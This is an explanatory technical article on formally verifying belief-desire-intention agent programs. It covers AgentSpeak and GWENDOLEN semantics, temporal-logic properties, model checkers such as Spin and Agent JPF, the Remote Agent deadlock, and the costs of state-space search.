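# Formal Verification and Assurance of Autonomous Agent Programs

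## What is an agent program, and what does it mean to verify one?

An agent program is software that pursues goals by repeatedly sensing its surroundings, deciding what to do and acting, without a person choosing its individual steps. Engineers have written such programs to sequence landing aircraft, manage satellites, control the speed of cars and search rubble for survivors. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to determine whether a program meets precisely stated requirements. Demand for it comes largely from the settings where agent programs are most useful. A planetary rover is too distant for direct control and an automated trading system acts within milliseconds, so an operator can't count on correcting a bad decision as it happens.

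In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher define autonomy as a system's ability to make its own decisions, and to act on them, without direct human intervention. An automatic system follows a script, while an adaptive system adjusts to its inputs through continuous feedback. For example, a legged robot that walks in a straight line and shortens its stride on ice is adaptive. Dennis and Fisher would call it autonomous only if it could also leave that line to examine something of interest. They concede that the distinction is often difficult to draw.

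### Beliefs, desires, intentions

Much of the research on verifying agent programs concerns the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes its three components as parts of a program's state. Beliefs hold the program's information about the world, desires hold its objectives, and intentions hold the course of action it has currently chosen. Despite the psychological names, a belief may be just a variable or a row in a database.

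Rao and Georgeff, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, argue that an agent program needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires, because the world changes while the program works out the best action and again while it acts. A program that recalculates at every change spends its time calculating, while a conventional program that runs to completion regardless may finish a task that no longer makes sense. Storing the chosen course as an intention lets the program keep to its choice and reconsider only when something significant happens. In OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport when they wrote, the scheduling agent kept its landing sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A shift in the wind alone did not reopen the schedule.

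BDI programmers usually write the plans in advance, because constructing a plan from scratch can take too long for a system with real-time deadlines. The Procedural Reasoning System of the 1980s worked in this way, and in 1996 Rao distilled its main features into a small language called AgentSpeak. A plan in this tradition has the form "trigger : guard ← body". The trigger is the event that calls for the plan, the guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs, and the body is a sequence of actions and subgoals. Here is part of a program for a warehouse robot:

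```
+battery_low : not docked      ← !at_dock; charge
+!at_dock    : path_clear      ← drive_to(dock)
+!at_dock    : not path_clear  ← call_operator
```

A plus sign marks something newly added, and an exclamation mark marks a goal to achieve. The first line therefore means that when the robot comes to believe its battery is low, and does not believe it is docked, it should get to the dock and then charge.

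An interpreter executes the program in an endless loop. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) presents the loop as an algorithm, and *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives formal rules for each step. Suppose the robot is halfway through inspecting some shelves and believes its path is clear. One cycle might go as follows.

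1. **Perceive.** The sensors deliver two percepts (pieces of information from outside), `path_clear` and `battery_low`.
2. **Update beliefs.** The interpreter compares the percepts with the stored beliefs. It already holds `path_clear`, so nothing happens. It lacks `battery_low`, so it adds the belief and records the event `+battery_low`. A belief that had dropped out of the percepts would produce a deletion event.
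3. **Select a plan.** The interpreter takes up one event and collects the plans whose triggers match it, which are the *relevant* plans. Only the first line matches. It then keeps those whose guards hold, the *applicable* plans. The belief `docked` is absent, so `not docked` holds, and the plan becomes a new intention beside the inspection.
4. **Execute one step.** The interpreter picks one intention and carries out the next item in its body. If it picks recharging, that item is the subgoal `!at_dock`, which creates an event for a later cycle. The second and third lines will then both be relevant, and only the second applicable, as long as the path stays clear.

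Under Vieira and colleagues' rules, the programmer supplies the functions that choose the event, the applicable plan and the intention. Interpreters also differ in detail. For instance, Bordini and colleagues' algorithm keeps expanding subgoals within a single cycle until it reaches an action.

### Why such programs are hard to assure

The robot's program has a bug, even though each line looks reasonable. If the battery runs low while a pallet blocks the way, the plan on the third line applies and the robot calls the operator. That finishes the plan, so a standard AgentSpeak interpreter treats the subgoal `!at_dock` as complete and moves on to the next step of the first plan, `charge`. The robot then tries to charge in the middle of an aisle. Testing the program only with a clear path would not reveal this bug.

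The fault depends on what the robot perceives and when. With three percepts that may each be present or absent, there are 8 possible inputs in a cycle and 8⁵ = 32,768 possible input histories over five cycles. Some of these histories are physically impossible, but someone has to determine which ones.

Concurrency adds to the difficulty. The interpreter for Jason, a widely used descendant of AgentSpeak, executes one action per cycle, so it is likely to have several plans in progress at any time, according to *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016). Two intentions of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways. In some of these, the robot reaches the dock, but the inspection intention drives it to the next shelf before the recharging intention executes `charge`.

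Recovery from failure further increases the number of possible executions. When a plan fails, a BDI interpreter typically tries another plan for the same event, and the actions already taken are not undone. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, illustrate this with one goal and two plans, the first consisting of actions a, b and c and the second of d and e. If actions never fail, there are two possible executions. If any action may fail and both plans stay applicable until tried, their execution rules allow 19, of which seven achieve the goal and twelve fail after trying both plans. They found that failure handling enlarged the range of behaviour far more than they had expected. An agent's history also matters, because pursuing a goal at the start may differ from pursuing it after another plan has failed partway.

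The warehouse robot has a less obvious problem of this kind. If `drive_to(dock)` fails and no other plan applies, the recharging intention fails with it. The belief `battery_low` remains, so the next percept doesn't change it and creates no event. Nothing starts the recharging again unless the programmer has written a plan for the failure.

### States, runs and properties

To reason about all of a program's possible behaviours together, verifiers describe them as states and runs. A state records the agent's beliefs, goals and partly executed intentions at one moment, along with any parts of the environment that the description includes. A run is a sequence of states, possibly infinite, that the program can produce from its starting state. A property is a precise statement about runs, and the program satisfies it if it is true of every run.

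Verifiers usually write properties in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The operator □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens:

□ ¬(charging ∧ ¬docked)

That is, the robot never charges away from the dock. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens:

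◇ docked

The operators can also be combined. The formula □(battery_low → ◇ docked) means that whenever the battery is low, the agent must be docked at that moment or later.

A finite part of a run is enough to refute a safety property, and the pallet example does so in a few cycles. Refuting ◇ docked takes an entire run without a docking, because after any finite part the robot might still dock. In a system with finitely many states, such a run can take the form of a loop that the system may repeat forever. Suppose the programmer repairs the third line by changing its body to `call_operator; !at_dock`. The robot now keeps calling the operator until the way is clear, and the pallet no longer leads it to charge in the aisle. But if nobody ever moves the pallet, the robot keeps calling forever and never docks.

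Properties of agent programs can also refer to beliefs. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) give the example that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, which can be written ◇ **B** at_goal. In a BDI language, **B** at_goal is true exactly when `at_goal` follows from the agent's stored beliefs. For software in general, such a formula has no definite meaning because, as Vieira and colleagues point out, there is no principled way to tell what an arbitrary piece of code believes. This difference is a large part of why verification researchers favour BDI languages.

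### Four kinds of evidence

To check whether a program has a property, a verifier can prove that it does, search for violations, test the program, or monitor it while it runs.

In *deductive verification*, the verifier describes the program by a logical formula ψ and derives the required property φ from it, by hand or with a proof assistant. The result is a theorem of the form ψ ⇒ φ, which can cover infinitely many states at once. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) says that theorem proving gives stronger and more general results than model checking, but requires time and highly skilled users. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the property may be false or the verifier may just not have found the proof.

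*Model checking* replaces the derivation with an automatic search of every state that a finite-state model M can reach. If the search finishes, the tool either confirms that φ holds on all runs of M or produces a run that violates it, and that run is often the most useful result for a developer. Ordinary model checking examines a model that somebody has written, while program model checking runs the actual code through all its possible executions. This removes the risk of a mismatch between the model and the code, but it is typically much slower.

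*Testing* examines a selection of runs, on the real system or in a simulator. It can include hardware, physics and people that no logical model captures well, and a single failed test proves that there is a fault in the system under test. Passing tests support conclusions only about the runs that took place, unless there is another reason to think the remaining runs are similar. Even tests that cover every path through the code can leave cases unchecked. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a program whose only instruction squares a number x. One test covers the program's single path but tries only one of indefinitely many values of x.

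*Runtime monitoring* checks a run in progress. A second program, the monitor, checks events against a property as they occur, and can report the moment when the robot starts to charge in the aisle. Monitoring doesn't require predicting what the environment will do, but it provides no information about runs that have not happened. While the robot is still operating, the monitor can confirm ◇ docked if the robot docks, but it can never show that the property is false.

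Of the four, model checking comes closest to an automatic and complete answer. Its main obstacle is *state explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of states as components are added. The warehouse robot's three yes-or-no beliefs give 2³ = 8 combinations. If its inspection and recharging intentions each have four possible stages, there are 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 states. Ten possible locations bring the number to 1,280. A second robot of the same kind, whose state can vary independently of the first's, gives 1,280² = 1,638,400 joint states, and a third gives more than two billion. Many of these states may be unreachable, but the growth is still exponential, so faster hardware helps little.

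The usual response is abstraction, which means merging states whose differences should not matter, such as all battery levels above a threshold. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016), which compares ways to generate tests for robots that work with people, reports that larger case studies need several rounds of abstraction before a model checker can handle them. The modeller must also judge which differences to discard, and may discard one that matters.

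### What a proof leaves open

Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the real need. They count testing and simulation as verification when used to check a system against its specification. A program can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the formula □(battery_low → ◇ docked) sets no deadline for docking, so a robot that is stranded for a week and then towed to the dock satisfies it. A proof tool won't detect this problem, because the defect is in the formula itself. Finding it takes a person who knows the warehouse and understands what the formula permits. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating such properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check whether the properties match what they wanted.

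Even with a correct specification, a proof depends on assumptions about the world. For example, we cannot prove from the robot's program alone that the battery never runs flat, because the program contains nothing about how fast the battery drains. The proof needs an added assumption, such as that the charge left when the warning appears is always enough to reach the dock. A worn battery can break this assumption, in which case the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid running flat.

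Dennis and colleagues warn that assumptions about the world are often buried in a model, where users and sometimes the modellers overlook them. They therefore recommend verifying what the agent chooses given its beliefs, for every combination of percepts it could receive, and stating any such assumptions separately. They say explicitly that the resulting guarantees cover the system's decisions and not their external effects. Rao and Georgeff drew the underlying distinction in 1995, when they chose the word "belief" over "knowledge" because assumptions about things like sensor accuracy sometimes fail in practice. For example, a robot with a faulty contact sensor can satisfy ◇ **B** docked, meaning that it eventually believes it has docked, while it is still two metres from the dock.

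## How does a model checker examine an agent's own source code?

In May 1999 an agent program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. One component planned activities to meet the mission's goals, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. Within a day the Executive stalled because two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could signal. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a model checker had exposed the same kind of error two years earlier in another part of the Executive.

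### The Remote Agent's missed signal

In 1997 Havelund and colleagues examined the part of the Executive that stops tasks from interfering with one another. A task that needs the camera switched on, for example, must first lock that condition in a table. A background process, the daemon, compares the table with a database of what currently holds on the spacecraft. If a locked condition breaks, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it. The team rewrote this part by hand, reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela, the modelling language of a checker called Spin. One of the two properties they checked was

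□(property_broken → ◇ tasks_informed)

which means that whenever a locked condition breaks, the tasks relying on it eventually find out. The exercise exposed five errors, three of which violated this property. One of the three arises as follows.

1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no conflict.
2. It checks a counter of recent events, finds nothing new, and prepares to sleep until the next event.
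3. Before it falls asleep, a condition breaks. The signal arrives and raises the counter, but the daemon has already read it.
4. The daemon goes to sleep, and the affected tasks carry on until some other event happens to wake it.

Havelund and colleagues proposed making the test and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt. The code that failed in flight had the same gap between a test and a wait. The fault occurs only if an event arrives within a very short interval, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never triggered it. Programmers had written the faulty code after the 1997 check ended, so the model could not have included it. The mission team found the cause within hours and completed the experiment that Friday. They decided not to send a patch to the spacecraft, partly because they had not tested it enough.

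Havelund's group then spent a weekend testing whether model checking could have caught the fault. They had the source code but did not know where the error was. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled those lines in Java and found the deadlock with Java PathFinder, which at that time translated Java into Promela. This is only modest evidence that a checker can find such faults unaided, because members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, which led them to the right lines. The checker then confirmed that the suspected error could happen.

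Both checks relied on models that people had made by hand, even the one in Java, because the flight code was in Lisp. Building the 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took one week. Nobody had proved that the simplifications preserved every error. Havelund and colleagues concluded that checking a design would never remove the need to check code, since code adds details that may each cause a failure. A source-code checker can find errors only in the code it is run on, and the 1997 team, which had set out to evaluate the technique, lacked the resources to verify the whole Executive. But if a tool can read the program directly, repeating the check after each change takes far less labour.

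### Translating AgentSpeak for existing checkers

The available model checkers could not read agent languages, just as they could not read Lisp. From 2003 onwards, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues developed two automatic translators for AgentSpeak, which they describe in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. One produces Promela for Spin, and the other produces Java for a newer version of Java PathFinder, which executes compiled Java directly.

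An ordinary AgentSpeak program can have infinitely many states, since nothing limits how many beliefs or unhandled events it accumulates. Bordini and colleagues therefore defined AgentSpeak(F), a finite version with nine numerical limits. Three apply to the text of the program: the number of terms in a predicate, of conditions in a guard and of variables in a plan. The remaining six cap what an agent can hold while it runs:

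- beliefs in total, and beliefs that share a predicate
- pending events
- plan instances in progress
- actions waiting for the environment to execute them
- stored messages

The user sets these limits in advance. If an agent exceeds one during the search, an assertion in the Promela model fails and the check stops. A limit that is too low therefore makes the check inconclusive, but it does not produce a false assurance.

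Some reasonable programs exceed any limit. The repaired warehouse robot, for example, calls the operator and then tries `!at_dock` again. Each new attempt starts a plan instance while the previous one waits underneath it. If nobody moved the pallet blocking the robot, plan instances would accumulate until the check stopped, and Spin would report an overflow instead of the endless wait that violates ◇ docked.

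AgentSpeak(F) also leaves out parts of the language. A belief can contain constants, as in `at(robot, shelf3)`, but not nested terms such as `at(robot, shelf(3))`. A plan cannot post a subgoal with an empty variable and receive the answer in it, although the programmer can store the answer as a belief instead. Bordini and colleagues left the handling of failed plans for future work, which is a substantial omission because failure handling greatly enlarges an agent's range of behaviour.

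In the Promela version, lists hold the beliefs, events, messages and intentions, and each plan becomes a procedure with a counter marking the next step. Each stage of the interpreter's cycle, such as updating beliefs or executing one step of an intention, runs without interruption. Spin tries every order in which several agents could perform these stages, so the check covers agents that run at different speeds. Within a single agent, however, the translated program by default handles events in order of arrival and gives each intention a turn. A successful check under this default does not cover an interpreter that schedules intentions differently.

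Bordini and colleagues tried the translators on two cleaning robots in a 5 by 5 grid. The first robot searches for garbage and carries it to the second, which burns it. They thought it obvious that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage at its own location, there will eventually be garbage at the second robot's location. This property can fail at the end of the job, when the first robot drops the last piece at the incinerator and the second burns it immediately. Until the first robot next updates its beliefs, it still believes the garbage is there, but no more will ever arrive. The fault lies in the property. Both checkers confirmed the other five properties.

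The Java translation needs few of the numerical limits, because Java's data structures can grow as a program runs. The user still has to keep those structures small enough for the search to finish. Java PathFinder was also much slower than Spin.

### One toolkit for several agent languages

Writing a separate translator for each agent language would mean encoding beliefs, goals and plans again each time. To avoid this, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, put the common parts into a set of Java classes called the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). It provides a belief base, a plan library, intentions, message boxes and the stages of a reasoning cycle. To add a language, a developer writes an interpreter for it from these parts. The interpreter for the language GOAL took about two weeks to write, and the one for SAAPL took about a week. The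 AIL's developers also designed a language, GWENDOLEN, to try out the toolkit.

A checker called Agent JPF (AJPF) then runs the interpreter, with the agent program loaded into it, on Java PathFinder's virtual machine. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine, which follows a single execution, this one saves the state wherever the execution could continue in more than one way, for example when two agents are both ready to act or when a sensor could return either of two readings. It follows one option until the program ends or reaches a state it has already been in. Then it returns to the latest saved state with an untried option and follows that option.

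The search ends only if the checker can detect repeated states. A counter of elapsed cycles would make every state look new, even if the robot were idle, and the search would never end. Developers can mark such bookkeeping data for the checker to ignore. AJPF also saves work by testing the property only after each complete reasoning cycle, so it can miss a condition that appears and disappears within one cycle.

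This arrangement checks the agent programmer's own code, but the result also depends on the interpreter. *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*, the web page of the MCAPL project that produced the toolkit, describes a plan for provably correct translations. By 2011 Dennis and colleagues had written interpreters, but proving that these were faithful was outside the scope of their work. Their GOAL interpreter implemented a variant of the published language, so a result for a GOAL program applies to another GOAL interpreter only if the two behave alike in every respect that matters to the property. The user must also supply a Java program to stand in for the environment, so some manual modelling remains.

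The toolkit is still available. The University of Manchester's *The MCAPL Framework* (2024) includes AJPF, GWENDOLEN, GOAL and a variant of GWENDOLEN for agents that direct conventional control systems.

### What the operators inspect

AJPF's property language adds five operators to temporal logic. Each tests data that the interpreter or the environment program holds at that moment. In the table, *ag* is an agent and *f* is a simple fact without variables.

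| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| **B**(ag, f) | f follows from the agent's belief base, under the language's own rules for deriving beliefs |
| **G**(ag, f) | f is among the agent's goals, which AIL reads from the goal commitments recorded in its intentions |
| **I**(ag, f) | f is among the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| **A**(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it |
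| **P**(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment program |

Suppose the warehouse robot ran on this toolkit. When it commits to `!at_dock`, **G**(robot, at_dock) becomes true. **I**(robot, at_dock) becomes true only after the robot has selected a plan, such as driving there. If someone then clears the aisle, **P**(path_clear) becomes true immediately, but **B**(robot, path_clear) stays false until the robot has processed the percept. The cleaning robot's stale belief came from this kind of delay.

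### Searching for a violation

Because each operator evaluates to true or false in every state, the rest of the method is ordinary model checking. To check a property φ, the tool looks for a run that satisfies its negation, ¬φ. It first converts ¬φ into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run one state at a time. Some of the automaton's own states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading that run. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the runs that violate φ.

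The negation of ◇ docked is □ ¬docked. Its automaton needs only one state, an accepting state that it can re-enter as long as the robot is not docked. When the robot docks, the automaton has no move left, and the checker stops exploring that branch because it can no longer lead to a violation.

Negating the safety property □ ¬(charging ∧ ¬docked) gives ◇(charging ∧ ¬docked). The automaton for this formula starts in a waiting state and moves to an accepting state when the robot charges while undocked. It then stays there because nothing later can undo the violation.

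The property □(battery_low → ◇ docked) takes more work to check. A run violates it if at some moment the battery is low and the robot never docks from then on. When the automaton reads a state with a low battery, the robot may or may not dock later, so the automaton branches. One branch assumes that the robot will never dock, and the other continues without that assumption. The checker has to explore both, so a complicated property can enlarge the search even if the program stays the same.

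The checker runs the program and the automaton in step, exploring pairs of one program state and one automaton state. It looks for a path from the start to a loop of pairs that includes an accepting state. The path and loop together form a *counterexample*, a description of one run that violates the property. If the checker explores every reachable pair without finding such a loop, no run of the program in that environment model violates φ.

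Checking the original warehouse robot against ◇ docked produces a counterexample. If `drive_to(dock)` fails, nothing restarts the recharging, so the robot finishes its inspection and stands idle. From then on, the program state repeats while the automaton remains in its accepting state. The counterexample shows the developer every percept and step that led to this loop, including the failed drive that the program had no plan to handle.

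### The search robot

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and colleagues illustrated the method with a small GWENDOLEN program before applying it to satellite software. In the program, a robot searches a grid for a person buried in rubble, whom it can detect only from the same square. It starts with the goal `leave`, which it achieves when it believes it can leave the area. GWENDOLEN keeps trying the plans for such a goal until the agent holds the corresponding belief.

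Two rules let the robot derive further beliefs. It believes `area_empty` if it believes every square is empty. A square counts as `unchecked` if the robot is not there, does not believe the square is empty and does not believe a human is in it. The plans for `leave` are as follows.

| Condition on the robot's beliefs | What the plan does |
|---|---|
| It has no position yet, and some square is unchecked | Records that square as its position and moves there |
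| It is at a square with no human, and another square is unchecked | Marks its square as empty, then records the other square as its position and moves there |
| It is at a square with no human, and no square is unchecked | Marks its square as empty |
| It is at a square and believes a human is there | Adds the belief `found` |
| It believes `area_empty` | Adds the belief `leave` |

Adding `found` triggers another plan, which sends the position to a second robot that lifts rubble. The plans that move the robot record its new position as a belief before issuing the movement command. The belief therefore appears whether or not the motors work, so inferring facts about the world from such beliefs requires further assumptions.

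The robot cannot infer that a human is present, so this belief has to come from its sensors. Dennis and Farwer's *Gwendolen* defines the language's reasoning cycle. A percept creates a new intention to change the belief base, rather than changing it directly as in AgentSpeak, so the programmer can treat unreliable information differently.

For the check, Dennis and colleagues replaced the sensors with an environment program that can report either a human or no human whenever the robot requests percepts. AJPF explores both possibilities. At the first square, one branch leads to `found`. In the other, the robot marks the square as empty and moves on, and the same choice arises again. If the robot received exactly one report per square and stopped at the first sighting, a 3 by 3 grid would give ten outcomes, with the human seen at one of the nine squares or at none. The actual search is larger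 because the interpreter polls the sensors repeatedly and the report can change each time, so a human can appear in a square and then vanish. Dennis and colleagues accept these implausible histories so that the result does not depend on a theory of how people or sensors behave.

They first verified that the robot believes it may leave only if it believes it has found the human or believes the area is empty:

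□(**B** leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty))

A violation would be a reachable state in which the robot believes `leave` but neither `found` nor `area_empty`. AJPF found none. One could have occurred if the programmer had shortened the program by merging the third and last plans in the table, so that the robot added `leave` directly when it saw no human and no square remained unchecked. The definition of `unchecked` leaves out the square where the robot is standing, so on reaching the ninth square without seeing a human, the robot would believe `leave` although it had marked only eight squares as empty. The counterexample would list the nine moves and the answers from the sensors. The developer would have to decide whether to correct the program or relax the property.

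The property does not require the robot to search, so a robot that never moved and never believed `leave` would satisfy it. Dennis and colleagues therefore also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been at every square. AJPF's language cannot express "every square", so they wrote out the nine cases, from ◇ **B** at(0,0) to ◇ **B** at(2,2).

The names in a formula must also match those in the program. Dennis and colleagues print the first property with `can_leave` where their program has `leave`, which is probably only a difference in presentation. If the formula given to the checker had contained this mismatch, the check would still have succeeded, because the robot would never have believed `can_leave` and an implication is true whenever its first part is false. A successful check is therefore more convincing if the verifier also confirms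 that some run makes the first part true.

### Are these really beliefs?

One may object that the method proves nothing about beliefs as philosophers and logicians use the word. Logicians commonly define belief through possible worlds, so that an agent believes a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. An agent then believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Many such logics also describe agents' beliefs about their own and others' beliefs. The search robot's belief `human` is just an entry that the program adds and removes in response to sensor data. Renaming it `x17` throughout the program and the formulas would not change any result.

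AgentSpeak(F) treats an agent as believing a statement is false whenever the statement is missing from its belief base. This has the odd result that a robot that has never looked at a square counts as believing nobody is there. GWENDOLEN avoids this by distinguishing between believing something is false and not believing it is true.

These modest definitions make the properties checkable. To use the possible-worlds definition, a verifier would first have to determine which situations count as possible for a given program, and the code does not usually settle that. Bordini and colleagues point out that Rao and Georgeff had developed algorithms for checking BDI logics against models, but had proposed no way to obtain those models from programs. If belief means that a fact follows from the stored data, a tool can test it in every state it reaches. The objection is right about the word, but the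 first property of the search robot is still an exact statement about when the program can add `leave`, which an engineer needs to know to explain why a robot abandoned a search.

The definitions limit which properties a verifier can check. AJPF's **B** applies only to simple facts, not to other beliefs, so no formula can state that the searcher believes the lifter believes the human is at a certain square. Robots that work together could fail because one is wrong about what another believes. Dennis and colleagues let developers supply a richer test of belief for a particular language, but the checker must still be able to run that test on the agent's stored state.

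## What does checking an agent program cost?

Dennis, Fisher and Webster report in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that an AJPF check can take minutes, hours or, in extreme cases, days. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the check runs separately from the robot, so it doesn't slow the robot's decisions. But the developer may have to wait hours for an answer after each change to the program.

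The most direct comparison of the tools uses the two cleaning robots on a 5 by 5 grid. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the AgentSpeak robots in GWENDOLEN and used AJPF to check one property, that the searching robot at some point intends to continue its search while believing that it is checking squares. They compared the result with those of the two earlier translators. The rates in the last column are the number of states divided by the time.

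| Checker | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds | about 5,100 |
| Java PathFinder, earlier translation | 236,946 | 18 hours | about 3.7 |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | about 0.7 |

AJPF explored the fewest states and still took about 500 times as long as Spin. Spin turns the model into a compiled C program, which moves between states very quickly. AJPF runs the interpreter on Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which is itself a Java program and executes the interpreter's low-level instructions, called bytecode, one by one. Java PathFinder typically saves a state only where the execution could branch, so a single step from one state to the next can involve a lot of bytecode.

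The two Java results are hard to compare because the tools date from different years. Bordini and colleagues had published the 18-hour result by 2006, and Java PathFinder had become much faster by 2011, when the AJPF result appeared. Dennis and colleagues concluded only that supporting several agent languages was unlikely to have made checking slower. The gap between AJPF and Spin is too large to be explained by the tools' ages, especially since Spin's time is one of the older results.

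### More agents and harder properties

Dennis and colleagues also found that the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents in two scenarios, though no test involved more than five agents. In the first, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it and the manager awards it to one of them. The researchers checked that the manager eventually believes all its goals are achieved. In the second, bidders send offers to an auctioneer, and the researchers checked that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. Some versions let bidders form coalitions, so that agents with 100 and 150 to spend can together outbid one with 200.

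The property affects the cost too. Dennis and colleagues checked several properties of one program, in which three agents bid for a single task *g*:

| Property | States |
|---|---|
| ◇(**G**(ag2, g) ∨ **G**(ag3, g)) | 79 |
| ◇(**I**(ag2, g) ∨ **I**(ag3, g)) | 79 |
| ◇ **P**(g) | 106 |
| ◇ **B**(ag1, g) | 152 |
| □(**G**(ag2, g) → ◇ **A**(ag2, g)) | 281 |

Checking intentions instead of goals made no difference. The temporal operators matter more. When checking ◇p, AJPF can abandon a branch as soon as p holds, so a condition that becomes true early leaves little to search. This probably explains why the first two properties took the least work to check. The last property does not allow this, because the agent could adopt the goal again later and then fail to act on it.

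### Leaving out irrelevant plans

*Slicing* reduces the search by first removing the parts of a program that cannot affect the property. Suppose the warehouse robot had an extra plan that displays the number of inspected shelves on a screen. If nothing else depends on the screen, deleting this plan cannot change whether the robot charges away from the dock, and the checker no longer has to explore every interleaving of that plan with the others. The inspection plan has to stay, even though it contains no reference to the battery, because it can move the robot off the dock between two steps of recharging. A slicing tool must therefore trace indirect effects as well as direct ones.

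Bordini, Fisher and colleagues published a slicing method for agent programs in 2009. The AIL did not include it in 2011, and Dennis and colleagues had still not explored it in AJPF when they wrote *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, so they had not measured how much time it would save there.

### Reusing the state graph

Their two-stage method deals with a different source of waste, which is that AJPF normally runs the whole program again for every property. During each run, AJPF builds a compact graph that represents each state by only a number and the truth values of the facts that the property mentions. The two-stage method writes this graph to a file that another model checker can read.

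Dennis and colleagues tested the method with Spin on a program that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies, which could arrive in any combination. The simplest property was that the program never believes something bad has happened. The other properties required this only if certain assumptions held. One such assumption was that whenever the program has told a satellite its position, the program eventually believes the satellite is maintaining that position.

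| Assumptions in the property | AJPF alone | AJPF generating the graph | Spin checking the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| Four | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| Five | stack overflow | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Exporting the graph saved almost no time when checking a single property, because generating the graph took nearly all the time. But exporting it made the last check possible, because AJPF had failed while building the automaton for that check's property.

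The time saving comes from reusing one graph for several properties. Based on the measured times, generating one graph with the facts needed for all six properties in the test would take about 22 minutes, and Spin would need roughly another minute to check them all. AJPF alone took 80 minutes for the first five. But a developer needs a new graph after any change to the program, such as repairing an error, and also to check a property about a belief that the old graph did not record.

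*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an earlier paper by the same team (Dennis, Fisher and Webster), reported times about half as long for the same six properties on a laptop with the same specification. Exporting was slightly faster than using AJPF alone in the earlier test, but slightly slower in the later one. The twofold difference between two runs of one experiment is a good reason to give little weight to small differences between tools.

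AJPF can also export its graph to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Dennis and colleagues tested this on a series of programs that control an unmanned aircraft, with graphs of 16 to 408 states. AJPF took between 1 and 19 seconds to generate each graph, and PRISM then took 1.3 seconds each time, most of it overhead that doesn't depend on the program.

Exporting has some drawbacks. AJPF can no longer abandon a branch early, because another property may depend on the rest of it. For the largest aircraft program, AJPF generated 408 states for PRISM, but it explored only 343, in 13 seconds, when it checked a single non-probabilistic property itself. Slicing is also hard to combine with a reusable graph, because a slice made for one property may lack plans that matter to the next. If a regulator demands evidence that the verification tools are reliable, the developer has to provide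 it for both tools, and possibly for their combination.

### Generating states directly from an interpreter

In 2010 Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk built a model checker directly on top of an interpreter for GOAL, so the interpreter didn't have to run inside Java PathFinder's slow virtual machine. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, report that the GOAL checker outperformed both AJPF and a checker based on the language Maude, but they don't say by how much. The comparison used blocks-world problems, in which a single agent rearranged stacks of blocks and its actions had predictable results. The GOAL checker also had no techniques for reducing the number of states, so its advantage might not carry over to larger programs.

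Yang and Holvoet's language, vGOAL, is based on GOAL. Its translator automatically generates a state graph for two established checkers, NuSMV and Storm, using the decision procedure from vGOAL's interpreter to determine what each agent could do next. A vGOAL agent pursues its goals one at a time, so its decisions depend on its beliefs and current goal, but not on the goals still waiting. When a combination of beliefs and current goals recurs, the translator reuses the earlier result. Yang and Holvoet also prove that the graph has the same behaviour as the vGOAL specification.

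The test case for the translator was a warehouse system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. Any action can fail, and a fourth agent decides which robot may enter each location. With one delivery per robot, all from the same station, the graph had 1,799 states. Generating it took 90 seconds, and NuSMV checked two properties in under 2 seconds. With three deliveries per robot from a mix of stations, the graph had 45,743 states. Generating it took almost seven hours, and NuSMV took another 24 minutes.

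The number of states had grown 25-fold but the generation time 277-fold, so each state took about 11 times as long to generate on average. As with AJPF, generating the graph was the bottleneck. The figures don't show which of the two tools is faster, because the programs and computers were different. Yang and Holvoet leave a comparison with the MCAPL toolkit for future work.

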